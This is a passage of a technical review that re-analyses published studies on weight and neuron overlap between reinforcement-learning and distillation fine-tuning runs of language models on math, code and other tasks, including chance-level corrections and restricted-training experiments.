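The published comparisons of individual weights come mainly from four studies. In each, separate runs share more changed weights than expected by uniform chance. Only *To Mix or To Merge* compares a math run and a code run trained with the same settings, and it also includes runs on other tasks. Its math and code runs overlap no more with each other than either does with an instruction-following run.

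### Math and code next to other tasks

The five runs in *To Mix or To Merge* start from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B-Base and last 400 updates each. The math run uses 22,056 problems, the code run 19,169, the science run 19,670 multiple-choice questions and the instruction-following run 16,575 prompts. The tool-use run uses 10,229 tasks in which the model acts as a workplace assistant and calls tools over several turns. At 128 problems per update, the math run goes through its problems about 2.3 times and the tool-use run about 5 times.

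Math and instruction following are well matched for this purpose because both use all-or-nothing rewards. A math answer earns 1 if it matches the known solution, and an instruction-following answer earns 1 only if it satisfies every instruction in the prompt.

The paper counts a weight as changed if it differs from its starting value by more than 0.1%, the same relative rule that Zhu and colleagues use. It calculates the Jaccard overlap for each pair of runs in seven matrices of layer 17, four from the attention heads and three from the feed-forward block, which processes each position in the text separately. The chance level is the overlap between two random sets that each cover 30% of the weights, roughly the average share changed in the real runs.

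| Pair | Query | Key | Value | Output | Feed-forward down | Feed-forward up | Feed-forward gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math and code | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Math and instruction following | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Math and tool use | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Code and instruction following | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
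| Instruction following and tool use | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Code and tool use | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Science and any other run | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Random sets | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Assuming each run changes 30% of the weights, a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 corresponds to a phi of about 0.48. Both runs would change the same 19% of the weights, compared with 9% expected if each run changed weights uniformly at random.

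The first five pairs have identical figures in all seven matrices, even though they include both a pair of reasoning subjects and a pair of tasks that are neither math nor code. Code and tool use have the highest overlap. *To Mix or To Merge* classifies math, code and science as the reasoning domains, and the three pairs among them average 0.461. The six pairs that combine one of these domains with instruction following or tool use average 0.466. If a shared reasoning mechanism determined which weights change, the average for the reasoning pairs should be clearly higher.

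Because the figures are rounded, the math and code runs might still share slightly more weights than the math and instruction-following runs do. Two figures that both round to 0.47 can differ by almost 0.01, which at this density is just under 0.3% of the weights in a matrix. That difference would be tiny compared with the 19% that the math and code runs have in common.

Unequal densities could hide a larger effect, and the paper gives only an average density, not one for each run. Suppose the math run changed 30% of the weights, the code run 35% and the instruction-following run 25%. A Jaccard overlap of 0.47 would then mean a phi of 0.47 for math and code but 0.51 for math and instruction following. If the code run had the lower density of the two, math and code would have the higher phi. The densities of all five runs would be enough to settle this.

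Density might also explain why science has lower overlap scores. If the science run changed 27% of the weights and the other runs changed 30%, pairs that include science would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.46 even with the same phi as the other pairs. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 is not enough to conclude that science training uses different parts of the model.

Other layers show the same pattern as layer 17. In nine layers from the 1st to the 33rd, the math-code overlap stays between 0.45 and 0.47, with the lowest values in the 1st and 5th. The paper reports that the other pairs behave similarly. However, it uses the same chance level of 0.18 for every layer, so a layer with slightly lower density would appear to have slightly less agreement.

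The study has no second run on any subject, so it can't show how close 0.47 is to the same-subject ceiling. The domains also move the shared weights in somewhat different directions, which a list of which weights changed doesn't record.

### How much weight size could explain

The chance level of 0.18 does not reflect that small weights change most easily in every run. Calculating a chance level that accounts for weight magnitude exactly requires the checkpoints from these runs, but a rough estimate is possible without them.

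Suppose that the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve centred on zero. Each run moves every weight by a random amount, which follows a second bell curve, and a weight counts as changed if it moves by more than a fixed percentage of its own size. The widths of the two curves then matter only through the density $p$ that they produce. Two unrelated runs with this density share, on average, the following fraction of the weights:

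$$s_{\text{size}} = 2p - 1 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\cos^2\frac{\pi p}{2}\right)$$

When $p = 0.5$, the weight's size and its two movements, each suitably scaled, are three random numbers from the same distribution. Both runs change the weight only if its size is the smallest of the three, which happens one time in three, compared with one in four under uniform chance.

At a density of 30%, the formula gives a shared fraction of 18.4% and a Jaccard overlap of 0.44. The measured figures are about 19.2% and 0.47. On this estimate, weight size alone would produce most of the gap between 0.18 and 0.47.

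Real weights may not follow a bell curve closely, and some may move further than others in every run. The agreement with the measured value therefore doesn't prove that weight size causes the excess over 0.18, but it makes the excess poor evidence for any other cause.

*To Mix or To Merge* also repeats the math-code comparison at five thresholds, which allows a second check. The density at each threshold can be calculated from the chance level the paper reports, and the formula then gives the expected overlap.

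| Relative change needed | Implied density | Chance level | Measured overlap | Expected from weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | about 10% | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| More than 0.5% | 23% | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| More than 0.1% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| More than 0.01% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| More than 0.001% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The paper presents the sweep as a sign that its result is robust, since the overlap is far above chance at every threshold. At the strictest threshold, the overlap is about eight times chance. But the estimate from weight size is almost as far above chance, and it is within 0.02 of the measured overlap at every threshold.

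If the checkpoints are in bf16, the last three thresholds are also equivalent, because all three are below the smallest possible change of 0.39%. The results suggest that the files were bf16, because in float32 a threshold of 0.001% would have counted far more weights as changed and raised the chance level well above 0.18.

The two stricter thresholds do measure something different, but they favour small weights even more than rounding does. To pass the 1% threshold, a bf16 weight has to move by two or three spacings. At this study's learning rate of 0.000002, a weight of 0.02 needs about 100 steps in one direction to move by 1%, and a weight of 0.001 needs about 5. Phi rises from about 0.47 at the loosest threshold to 0.54 at the strictest. Weight size predicts this rise, since the strictest threshold selects mainly small weights, so the rise is not by itself evidence that the runs agree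 most on their most important changes.

These figures are also slightly inconsistent. The main comparison gives a math-code average of 0.47 at the 0.1% threshold, but the sweep gives 0.45 for what should be the same measurement. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is at least as large as the gap between science and the other domains. This is another reason not to interpret that gap.

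The same formula leaves slightly more of the overlap unexplained for the five public runs that Zhu and colleagues compare. The runs' Jaccard overlap averages 0.58 across seven matrices, and the formula predicts about 0.55 from weight size alone. The corresponding phi values are about 0.33 and 0.27.

The raw Jaccard figures need this conversion because the runs change a larger share of the weights in some matrices than in others. The output matrix has the highest phi of the seven, about 0.37, compared with 0.31 for the value matrix, even though its Jaccard overlap is the lowest (0.55) and the value matrix's is the highest (0.60). The runs change fewer weights in the output matrix, so less overlap is expected there by chance.

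### Runs that have a subject in common

Zhu and colleagues tabulate only averages, so we can learn little about math and code in particular from their 0.58. Because the ProRL mixture includes both math and code, only two of the ten pairs formed by their five runs have no subject in common. Those two pair DeepScaleR with each of the code runs. The overlap for each pair is plotted only as a heat map in an appendix.

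The paper describes the five runs as independent and their data as disjoint. Its list of checkpoints casts doubt on the data being disjoint, since it gives the same mixed data source for both ProRL runs. The runs would also not be independent if the second ProRL run continued from the first, because every weight changed in the earlier run would be more likely to count as changed in the later one. That pair could noticeably raise the average. If its overlap were 0.85, for example, the other nine pairs would average 0.55, which is about what weight size alone predicts. An average without the ProRL pair would remove this doubt.

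Mukherjee and colleagues made the only published comparison of two runs that are identical except for the random seed. They trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT twice with DPO on the same general-purpose preference data, for one pass at a batch size of 32. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. The one-sided overlaps were 60.5% and 60.6%, compared with 36.7% expected by uniform chance, so phi was about 0.38.

A third run from the same checkpoint used math answers written by another model, each labeled correct or incorrect. DPO learns from pairs of answers, so each correct answer was matched with a randomly chosen wrong one. The paper describes this as a change of data, but the subject also changed from general chat to math. The comparison is therefore one of the few published ones that resemble a test of a reasoning run against a control.

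The math run was much sparser and changed only 14.6% of the weights. Of those, 67.1% had also changed in the general run, against 36.7% expected by chance. These shared weights made up 26.7% of the general run's changed weights, against 14.6% expected by chance. The log odds ratio falls only from 1.64 for the two seeds to 1.49 for the two subjects. Phi falls more, from 0.38 to 0.26, but part of that drop may come from the unequal densities, which keep phi from exceeding 0.54 and don't limit the log odds ratio.

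Most of the agreement between the two seeds therefore remains when the subject changes. This fits the idea that the starting model matters more than the training problems. However, there is only one pair of each kind, and both use DPO on fixed answers. The two datasets also differ in size, so one pass through each gives a different number of updates, which would affect the densities.

The third comparison, which Mukherjee and colleagues call a stress test, changes the seed, the data and the algorithm together. It starts from a different model, Eurus-2-7B-SFT, and compares a DPO run with the public PRIME model. The DPO run changed 12.9% of the weights, and 59.1% of these also changed in the PRIME run, against 23.0% expected by chance. Of the weights that changed in the PRIME run, 33.2% also changed in the DPO run, against 12.9% expected by chance.

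The stress test has a higher log odds ratio (1.91) than the two runs that differ only in seed, but it can't be ranked against the other two comparisons. The starting models have different weights, and the share of weights that change easily may differ between them. The higher ratio is therefore not evidence that changing everything makes runs agree more. Each comparison can still be judged against its own chance level.

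*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) covers the same seven algorithms as the earlier study, gives the same breakdown of the PRIME run's weights, and reports the same overlap between seeds, about 60%. These figures restate the earlier study's results and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Balashov also puts the chance level for the two seeds at about 20%, but it is 36.7%. The error makes the overlap look like three times the chance level instead of 1.65 times.

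### Runs that learn from the same teacher

The highest published agreement comes from on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues ran it on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with two teachers, DeepScaleR and JustRL, both trained from that same checkpoint with reinforcement learning. They counted weights with the absolute rule, as Mukherjee and colleagues did.

Two runs with JustRL as the teacher but different training problems each changed about 30% of the weights, and 72% of those were the same in both runs. Phi is about 0.60. Weight size alone would give about 0.45 at this density under the relative rule, so it doesn't seem to explain all of the overlap. The shared teacher is an obvious candidate for the rest, because both students learn to imitate the same model.

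Part of the difference may come from computing the overlap over all the model's parameters at once. If a quarter of the weights were in matrices that neither run changed, phi in the rest of the model would be 0.53 instead of 0.60.

Changing the teacher lowered phi to about 0.48. The run taught by DeepScaleR changed 17.0% of the weights, and 78.5% of those also changed in the run taught by JustRL.

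They also compared distillation with reinforcement learning. Of the weights that changed in the DeepScaleR run, 51.8% also changed in the student distilled from it, and 67.5% of the student's changed weights had also changed in DeepScaleR. This is weaker evidence for a fixed subnetwork than the same overlap between independent runs would be, because the student was trained to imitate DeepScaleR, which differed from the student's starting point only by the weight changes being compared.

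A second comparison of this kind avoids the problem. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, which reads images as well as text, and the distillation teacher is a separate model with 7 billion weights. Distillation changed 33.2% of the weights and reinforcement learning changed 12.0%. Distillation also changed three quarters of the weights that reinforcement learning changed, and phi is about 0.33.

These runs show that two runs with the same teacher can agree more closely than the math and code runs in *To Mix or To Merge*. None of them tests the difference between math and code.

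### The figures side by side

The phi values below were calculated from published densities and overlaps, as were the Jaccard values for studies that report only one-sided overlap. Where a study gives only a chance level, the density was calculated from that level by assuming that both runs are equally dense.

| Study | Pair | Densities | Jaccard | Uniform chance | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
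| *To Mix or To Merge* | Math and code | 30% assumed | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Math and instruction following | 30% assumed | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Math and tool use | 30% assumed | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Science and any other run | 30% assumed | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Average of ten pairs | about 60% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
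| Mukherjee and colleagues | Different seeds | 36.7%, 36.7% | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | General and math data | 36.7%, 14.6% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Different seed, data and algorithm | 12.9%, 23.0% | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Yu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning and distillation, 1.5B model | 22.1%, 17.0% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Yu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning and distillation, vision model | 12.0%, 33.2% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
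| Yu and colleagues | Distillation, different teachers | 17.0%, 30.2% | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Yu and colleagues | Distillation, different data | 30.2%, 30.0% | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Zhu and colleagues' runs would rank first by raw Jaccard overlap, but they rank near the bottom by phi. The runs changed so many weights that even random sets of the same size would overlap by 0.43.

The math-code phi of 0.48 and the two-seed phi of 0.38 come from studies too different to show that math and code runs agree better than two runs on identical data. The studies use different models and algorithms, and one measures overlap in single matrices while the other pools the whole model. They also use different rules for what counts as a changed weight, and the absolute rule misses many changes in very small weights, which are the changes unrelated runs are most likely to share. Comparisons are safe only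 within a study and between runs from the same checkpoint.

By that standard, the evidence on math and code consists of one run of each. The best available addition would be JustRL, a public math run that starts from the same checkpoint as DeepScaleR, DeepCoder and Archer-Code. Yu and colleagues measured how many of JustRL's weights changed, but they did not publish its overlap with DeepScaleR. Because both are math runs, their overlap could serve as a rough ceiling for the two math-code pairs in Zhu and colleagues' heat map.

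Comparisons between pairs of runs would need to account for the maximum possible overlap, which is lower when one run changes many more weights than the other. Under the absolute rule, JustRL changed 65% of the weights and DeepScaleR 22%. Even if every weight in the smaller set were also in the larger one, the Jaccard overlap would be only 0.34 and phi 0.39. Judging by Jaccard overlap alone, a reader could conclude that two math runs agree less than a math run and a code run, when the pairs actually differ in how much of the model each run changed.

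## Neurons, direction of change and transfer between domains

A list of changed weights leaves out how far each weight moved and in which direction. Two runs could change many of the same weights but make their largest changes in different parts of the model, or move those weights in opposite directions. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* examines both possibilities in runs on math, code, question answering and creative writing.

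### Grouping weights into neurons

The feed-forward block of each layer has three matrices, called gate, up and down. Neuron $i$ consists of row $g_i$ of the gate matrix, row $u_i$ of the up matrix and column $d_i$ of the down matrix. For an input $x$, its activation is

$$h_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

where SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for strongly negative inputs. The neuron then adds $h_i d_i$ to the block's output. Its weights only have an effect together, so it makes sense to add up their changes. The paper scores each neuron by its total squared change:

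$$s_i = \|\Delta g_i\|^2 + \|\Delta u_i\|^2 + \|\Delta d_i\|^2$$

Squaring gives large changes much more influence than small ones. The smallest visible change to a 0.001 weight adds only 1/256 as much to the score as the smallest visible change to a 0.02 weight. Small weights probably supply much of the overlap between changed sets, but they add little to this score. Two runs could therefore overlap closely in which weights changed but much less in which neurons changed most.

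The four runs used GRPO and started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model with 4 billion weights. Each run used 5,120 training examples and a learning rate of 0.000001, and each left 77 to 89% of the weights almost unchanged.

The researchers kept the checkpoint with the best validation score in each subject, so the runs differ in length: 525 updates for math, 600 for code, 705 for question answering and 120 for creative writing. At 256 problems per update, the math run went through its examples about 26 times and the creative-writing run 6 times. The reward is all-or-nothing for math and question answering, the fraction of tests passed for code, and another language model's judgment for creative writing.

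In each of the model's 36 layers, the paper selects the 10% of neurons with the highest scores, about 973 of 9,728. It calculates the Jaccard overlap between two runs' selected neurons in every layer and averages the results. The creative-writing ranking may be noisier than the others because it reflects only 120 updates.

### What an overlap of 0.19 means

The average overlap is below 0.19 for every pair of subjects. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* calls this weak and concludes that the runs mostly change different neurons. It doesn't compare the overlap with chance. Two random sets that each contain 10% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 0.053 (0.1/1.9).

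A pair with an overlap close to 0.19 would therefore share about 311 neurons per layer, more than three times the roughly 97 that two random sets would share. Because 0.19 is an upper limit, some pairs may be much closer to chance. At 0.10, for example, a pair would share about 177 neurons.

Comparing only the top 10% of neurons is also a demanding test, because a neuron just below the cut-off counts the same as one that hardly changed. If the scores in both runs followed a bell curve, an overlap of 0.19 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two runs' scores across all neurons, which few people would call weak. Real scores may be more skewed, so calculating the rank correlation directly would be better.

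*To Mix or To Merge* describes its overlap between changed weights as "significant", which is compatible with the description in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*. The first paper counts every visible change to a weight and compares a Jaccard overlap of about 0.47 with a chance level of 0.18. The second counts only the neurons that changed most and judges its score without a chance level. Relative to chance, the neuron overlap could be larger, at up to 3.6 times the chance level compared with 2.6 times for the weight overlap. Measured by phi, the neuron overlap is smaller, at no more than 0.24 compared with about 0.48.

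The neuron comparison also lacks a same-subject ceiling, a measure of how much two runs on the same subject overlap. If two math runs shared only 35% of their most-changed neurons, a math-code pair that shared 32%, near the upper limit, would overlap almost as much.

The overlap expected by chance could also be higher than 0.053, because weight size may make some neurons easier to change than others. How often the model uses a neuron could matter even more.

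### Changed neurons and active neurons

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* also ranks neurons by how active they are in each subject. It averages the size of each neuron's activation over the tokens in each text and then over the texts. The 10% most active neurons in each layer form the active set, so the chance level is again 0.053.

| Comparison | Jaccard | Share of each set in common | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
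| Random sets | 0.053 | 10% | 0 |
| Most-changed neurons, upper limit for any pair | 0.19 | 32% | 0.24 |
| Active neurons, creative writing and another subject | 0.263 to 0.296 | 42 to 46% | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Active neurons, math and question answering | 0.515 | 68% | 0.64 |

Unlike the overlap in weights, the overlap in active neurons clearly depends on which subjects are compared. Math and question answering share far more active neurons than creative writing shares with any other subject. This may not be due to shared reasoning, because the question-answering data cover a wide range of graduate subjects, some of which involve calculation, and both tasks require a final answer in a box. Even creative writing overlaps with the other subjects about five times as much as expected by chance, so many neurons seem to be active whatever the model is writing.

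On average across all pairs and layers, 97.39% of the neurons that two runs both changed heavily are also highly active in both subjects. A random selection of neurons would give only about 4 to 7% in the pairs with published scores, because that is the share of a layer's neurons that are highly active in both subjects. However, many neurons that are active in both subjects were not heavily changed by both runs. Math and question answering have about 660 active neurons per layer in common, but at most about 311 neurons are among the most changed in both runs.

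Training offers a simple reason for the link. If $y$ is the block's output and $L$ is the loss, the gradient on a neuron's down column is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = h_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}$$

The gradient on a neuron's down-projection column scales with the neuron's activation, so the gradient is almost zero when the activation is. Adam's scaling offsets part of this difference between neurons, but a rarely active neuron still gets fewer useful gradients.

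Much of the overlap between changed neurons could arise just because the same neurons are active in both subjects. Suppose each run picks 60% of its most-changed neurons at random from its own subject's active set and the other 40% at random from the rest of the layer. Math and question answering would then have a changed-neuron overlap of about 0.16, three times the uniform chance level of 0.053, and 88% of their jointly changed neurons would be jointly active. Creative writing would have an overlap of about 0.11 with other subjects. The 60% is invented, and the measured share of jointly changed neurons that are jointly active is 97.39%, higher than this model predicts.

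An analyst could allow for this by matching neurons by their activity in the starting model, just as the magnitude-matched chance level matches weights by size.

### Direction of change

Even complete overlap says nothing about direction. Suppose a neuron has two weights, and a math run changes them by +2 and +1 in some small unit. A code run could change them by +4 and +2, which is the same direction, or by −2 and −1, which is the opposite direction. It could also change them by +1 and −2, which is at right angles to the math update. Both runs change both weights in all three cases. Cosine similarity tells the cases apart:

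$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 in the first case, −1 in the second and 0 in the third.

*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* calculates this score from all the gate, up and down weights of each neuron that is among the most changed in both runs, then averages the scores in each layer. For code and math, the average is clearly positive throughout the model. For math and question answering, it is negative in layers 3 to 6 and positive in layers 14 to 21. The average covers at most about 3% of the neurons in a layer and none of the attention weights.

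The paper argues that the direction of change distinguishes a pair of subjects that help each other from a pair in which one damages the other. When the model was trained in stages, its math score fell from 66.49 to 59.90 after training on question answering. However, the cosines come from separate runs that each started from the original model, and in those runs training on question answering helped math a great deal.

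| Training from the original model | Math score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.19 | |
| Math | 66.84 | +23.65 |
| Code | 59.63 | +16.44 |
| Question answering | 55.31 | +12.12 |
| Creative writing | 39.78 | −3.41 |

The negative cosines in layers 3 to 6 therefore come from a run that raised the math score by 12 points. Some of the gain from code and question answering may have little to do with reasoning. For example, the model may have learned to finish within the training limit of 16,384 tokens per answer.

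The damage also depends on the order of training. When math came after question answering, the question-answering score fell only from 63.31 to 63.00. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it can't by itself explain why only one order is harmful. The damage was also much smaller in another model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, whose math score fell by only 0.58 points after question-answering training.

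*To Mix or To Merge* takes the individual weights that both runs in a pair changed and calculates the cosine between the two sets of changes. The cosines are modestly positive for all pairs. Math, code and science are more similar to one another than to instruction following or tool use. The overlaps in the same matrices show no such grouping, so in this study the subject more visibly affects the direction of the changes than their location.

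The researchers add some unnecessary noise by using a random projection to reduce each set of changes to 256 numbers before calculating the cosines. They are concerned that cosine similarity is unreliable in very high dimensions, but two unrelated sets of a million changes would normally have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero, so even a small positive value would stand out. After projection, the typical error is about 0.06. Averaging over three or four matrices might reduce it to roughly 0.03, which could still matter when the similarities are modest. Using the full sets of changes would avoid this error. With only one run per subject, the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

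Two runs on the same subject can change many of the same weights without moving them in a common direction. Wu and colleagues compared two math models trained separately from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They found that 11.53% of the weights changed in both runs, compared with 3.3% expected by uniform chance. Of these shared weights, 49% (5.60% of all weights) moved in opposite directions, which is about what chance would give. The cosine similarity between the two updates was close to zero in nearly every layer.

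In their math-code pair, DeepScaleR and DeepCoder changed the same 18.45% of the weights, and only 1.92% of the weights moved in opposite directions. About 90% of the shared changes therefore had the same sign. Taken at face value, the changes in this pair match in direction far more often than those in the two 7-billion-weight math runs.

A shared training history could produce the same result. If one run had continued from the other, or both had gone through a common early stage, most of their shared changes would have the same sign whatever subject each trained on later. Subject also can't explain the differences among the 1.5-billion-weight math models. DeepScaleR and RLinf-math moved 6.48% of the weights in opposite directions, but DeepScaleR and E1-Math moved only 0.56%. If the signs were random, the second pair would have moved about 2.7% in opposite directions, even with an overlap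 no higher than uniform chance. Wu and colleagues list the same base model for all of these runs, but intermediate checkpoints could still connect some of them.

### Whether overlap predicts transfer

If shared parameters carry skills from one subject to another, runs that overlap more with the math run should improve math scores more. *To Mix or To Merge* allows a direct test because it evaluates every run on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The fine-tuned starting model scored 56.04 on AIME 2024 and 51.30 on AIME 2025. The overlaps below are averages over the seven matrices in layer 17.

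| Training | Overlap with math run | AIME 2024 | Gain in 2024 | Gain in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.47 | 67.81 | +11.77 | +9.22 |
| Science | 0.46 | 64.69 | +8.65 | +5.05 |
| Code | 0.47 | 61.61 | +5.57 | +3.86 |
| Tool use | 0.47 | 57.60 | +1.56 | +3.34 |

Overlap with math does not track the score gains in these runs. Instruction following and tool use overlap equally with math, but one raised the 2024 score by nearly 12 points and the other by less than 2. Science has the lowest overlap and the second-largest gain. The four runs rank in the same order in both years. Each competition has only 30 problems, but the model answered each problem 64 times, so random variation in its answers is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points. Another training seed could still change the order.

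The direction of an update doesn't predict the gains either. The code and science updates are closer in direction to the math update than the instruction-following update is, yet training on instruction following improved math performance the most.

Transfer also depends on its direction. Instruction-following training produced 54% of the AIME 2024 gain that math training did. Math training raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 79.48 to 80.59, about 10% of the gain from instruction-following training. Overlap can't predict this difference because, like any score that treats the two runs alike, it is the same in both directions.

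Training on tool use also helped some subjects more than others. Its overlap with code is about the same as its overlap with math, but it raised the score on one coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench v5, from 55.92 to 62.95, a larger gain than training on math, science or instruction following produced. The tool-use run therefore learned a lot that could transfer, but little of it improved competition math.

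Overlap in active neurons tracks transfer slightly better in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*. Training on creative writing, which has little of this overlap with math, lowered the math score, while training on question answering, which has the most, raised it. But training on code raised the score more than question answering did, despite less overlap. Three training subjects are too few to establish a pattern, and the creative-writing run was much shorter than the others.

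The paper's own mathematics suggests why these scores predict transfer so poorly. Let $L_A$ be the loss on subject $A$, $g_A$ its gradient before training on subject $B$, and $\delta_B$ the change in the weights from that training. The effect on subject $A$ is

$$\Delta L_A = g_A \cdot \delta_B + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta_B^\top \bar{H}_A\,\delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}_A$ is the average curvature of the loss along the way. The first term is negative, and therefore helpful, when training on $B$ moves the weights in a direction that also reduces the loss on $A$. The second term is usually harmful near a well-trained model, where most large movements increase the loss. Overlap measures neither the gradient nor the curvature.

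The equation may also explain why training order matters. Before any math training, the model can still improve a lot at math, so the first term can be large and question-answering training can help. After long math training, the gradient is close to zero and the second term matters more, so a similar update could hurt math performance. Math training after question answering may be harmless because the question-answering loss is less sensitive to the weights that math training changes.

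The first term would therefore be a better predictor of transfer from code to math. It is the product of the math gradient at the starting checkpoint and the weight changes from the code run, so it accounts for both the direction and the size of the changes. It can differ from the prediction for transfer from math to code. An analyst could calculate it from saved checkpoints and a batch of scored math answers, without training another model. It would be most reliable for small updates, for which the curvature term matters less.

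## Testing whether the shared parameters do any work

Two runs can change many of the same weights without those weights mattering much to either subject. The main way to test whether they matter is restricted training, in which a researcher chooses a set of weights, freezes all the others at their starting values and repeats training. At every step, the software multiplies the gradient on weight $i$ by $m_i$, which is 1 for the chosen weights and 0 for the rest.

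The result needs two comparisons: a run that trains every weight, and a run that trains a random set of the same size. A convenient score is the share of the full run's improvement that the restricted run achieves, which Zhang and colleagues call recovery:

$$R = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{set}} - \text{score}_{\text{start}}}{\text{score}_{\text{full}} - \text{score}_{\text{start}}}$$

If a chosen set has a recovery of 0.95 and a random set has 0.25, the choice of weights matters. If both have 0.95, the experiment shows only that the set is big enough to learn the task.

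### Retraining a run's own changed set

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight math model with PRIME and recorded which weights changed. They then trained the original model again with the same data, settings and number of updates, but updated only those weights. The restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, while the full run scored 69.8%. In a similar experiment with DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9 over five tests, compared with 40.3 for the full run.

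The PRIME difference is 12 problems out of 500, seven of them at the hardest level. With one run of each kind, a gap that small could easily be luck, so the experiment supports calling the result as good as full training, but not better. The two trained models also had nearly the same weights.

This does show that the small movements outside the changed set were unnecessary. They could have mattered, because many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on a model's answers. But Mukherjee and colleagues did not train a random set of the same size, so we can't tell whether the changed set was better than a random one. The public PRIME model changed 23% of its weights, and training a random 23% might also have worked.

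Even with that control, the experiment could not show that subjects share parameters. It used the math run to choose which weights to leave free, then trained on the same math problems again. The frozen weights had ended the first run almost where they started, so the second run mostly repeated the first. Testing whether math and code share parameters would require training on code while updating only the weights selected from the math run.

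### The dispute over random sets

Two studies from 2026 trained random sets of weights and reached opposite conclusions. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* trained 20 random sets, each with 1% of the model's weights, and found that nearly all matched or exceeded full training. Since the sets shared almost no weights, the paper concludes that a pretrained model contains a vast number of small sets that can each learn the task.

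Zhang and colleagues found that the model learned little when they trained only random sets of parameters of that size. They also trained sets of the parameters with the highest Fisher information in the starting model. That model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, scored 22.65% on the same 500 problems, and full training raised its score to 56.41%. The scores below are averages over four training seeds, and the random column also averages over two sets. The recovery figures for random sets are calculated from the average scores.

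| Share of weights trained | Random sets | Recovery | Highest-Fisher set | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 23.21 | 2% | 49.65 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 23.90 | 4% | 51.41 | 85% |
| 0.5% | 26.42 | 11% | 54.00 | 93% |
| 1% | 31.07 | 25% | 55.03 | 96% |
| 5% | 47.59 | 74% | 56.01 | 99% |

An unlucky draw can't explain the poor results at 1%, because the two random sets scored about the same, 30.93 and 31.21. The tasks don't explain the disagreement either. The largest model in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* was trained on competition math and tested on the same 500 problems, although the paper also includes a grade-school math test and an easy exercise in sorting names.

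The learning rates are very different, however.

| | *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Steps | 100 | 1,000 |
| Batch size | 512 | 32 |
| Learning rate, all weights | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Learning rate, random 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 |
| Farthest a weight in the random set could move at one learning rate per step | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

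*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* trained its random 1% sets at a learning rate 100 times higher than it used for full training, while Zhang and colleagues used one rate for everything. Even with a tenth as many steps, a weight in the first study's random sets could move 20 times as far as one in Zhang and colleagues' study. A movement of 0.01 is more than half the size of a typical weight in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

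The factor of 100 has a simple explanation. For a small step, the improvement in the training objective is approximately

$$\sum_{i \in S} g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $S$ is the set being trained, $g_i$ is the gradient on weight $i$ and $\delta_i$ is its step. Adam sets each step from that weight's own gradient history, so freezing other weights doesn't make the remaining ones move further. A random set with a share $f$ of the weights therefore produces about a share $f$ of the improvement. To make up for this, the learning rate has to rise by a factor of about $1/f$, which is 100 for a 1% set.

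The learning rates in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* follow this rule down to random sets with 0.1% of the weights, where the rate was 0.001, or 1,000 times the full-training rate. For sets with 0.01%, the rule would give 0.01, but the paper used 0.004 for the larger model and 0.001 for the smaller ones. Performance fell sharply at that size. The paper takes this as a sign that training needs a minimum number of trainable weights, but the low learning rate could account for some of the drop.

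Raising the learning rate makes the steps larger, so the curvature of the objective offsets more of the improvement expected from each step. If a set has 1% of the weights and each moves 100 times as far as in full training, the sum of the squared steps is 100 times larger. The part of the curvature effect that comes from each weight separately then grows by about the same factor. This may be why the runs on random sets collapsed more often than full training did.

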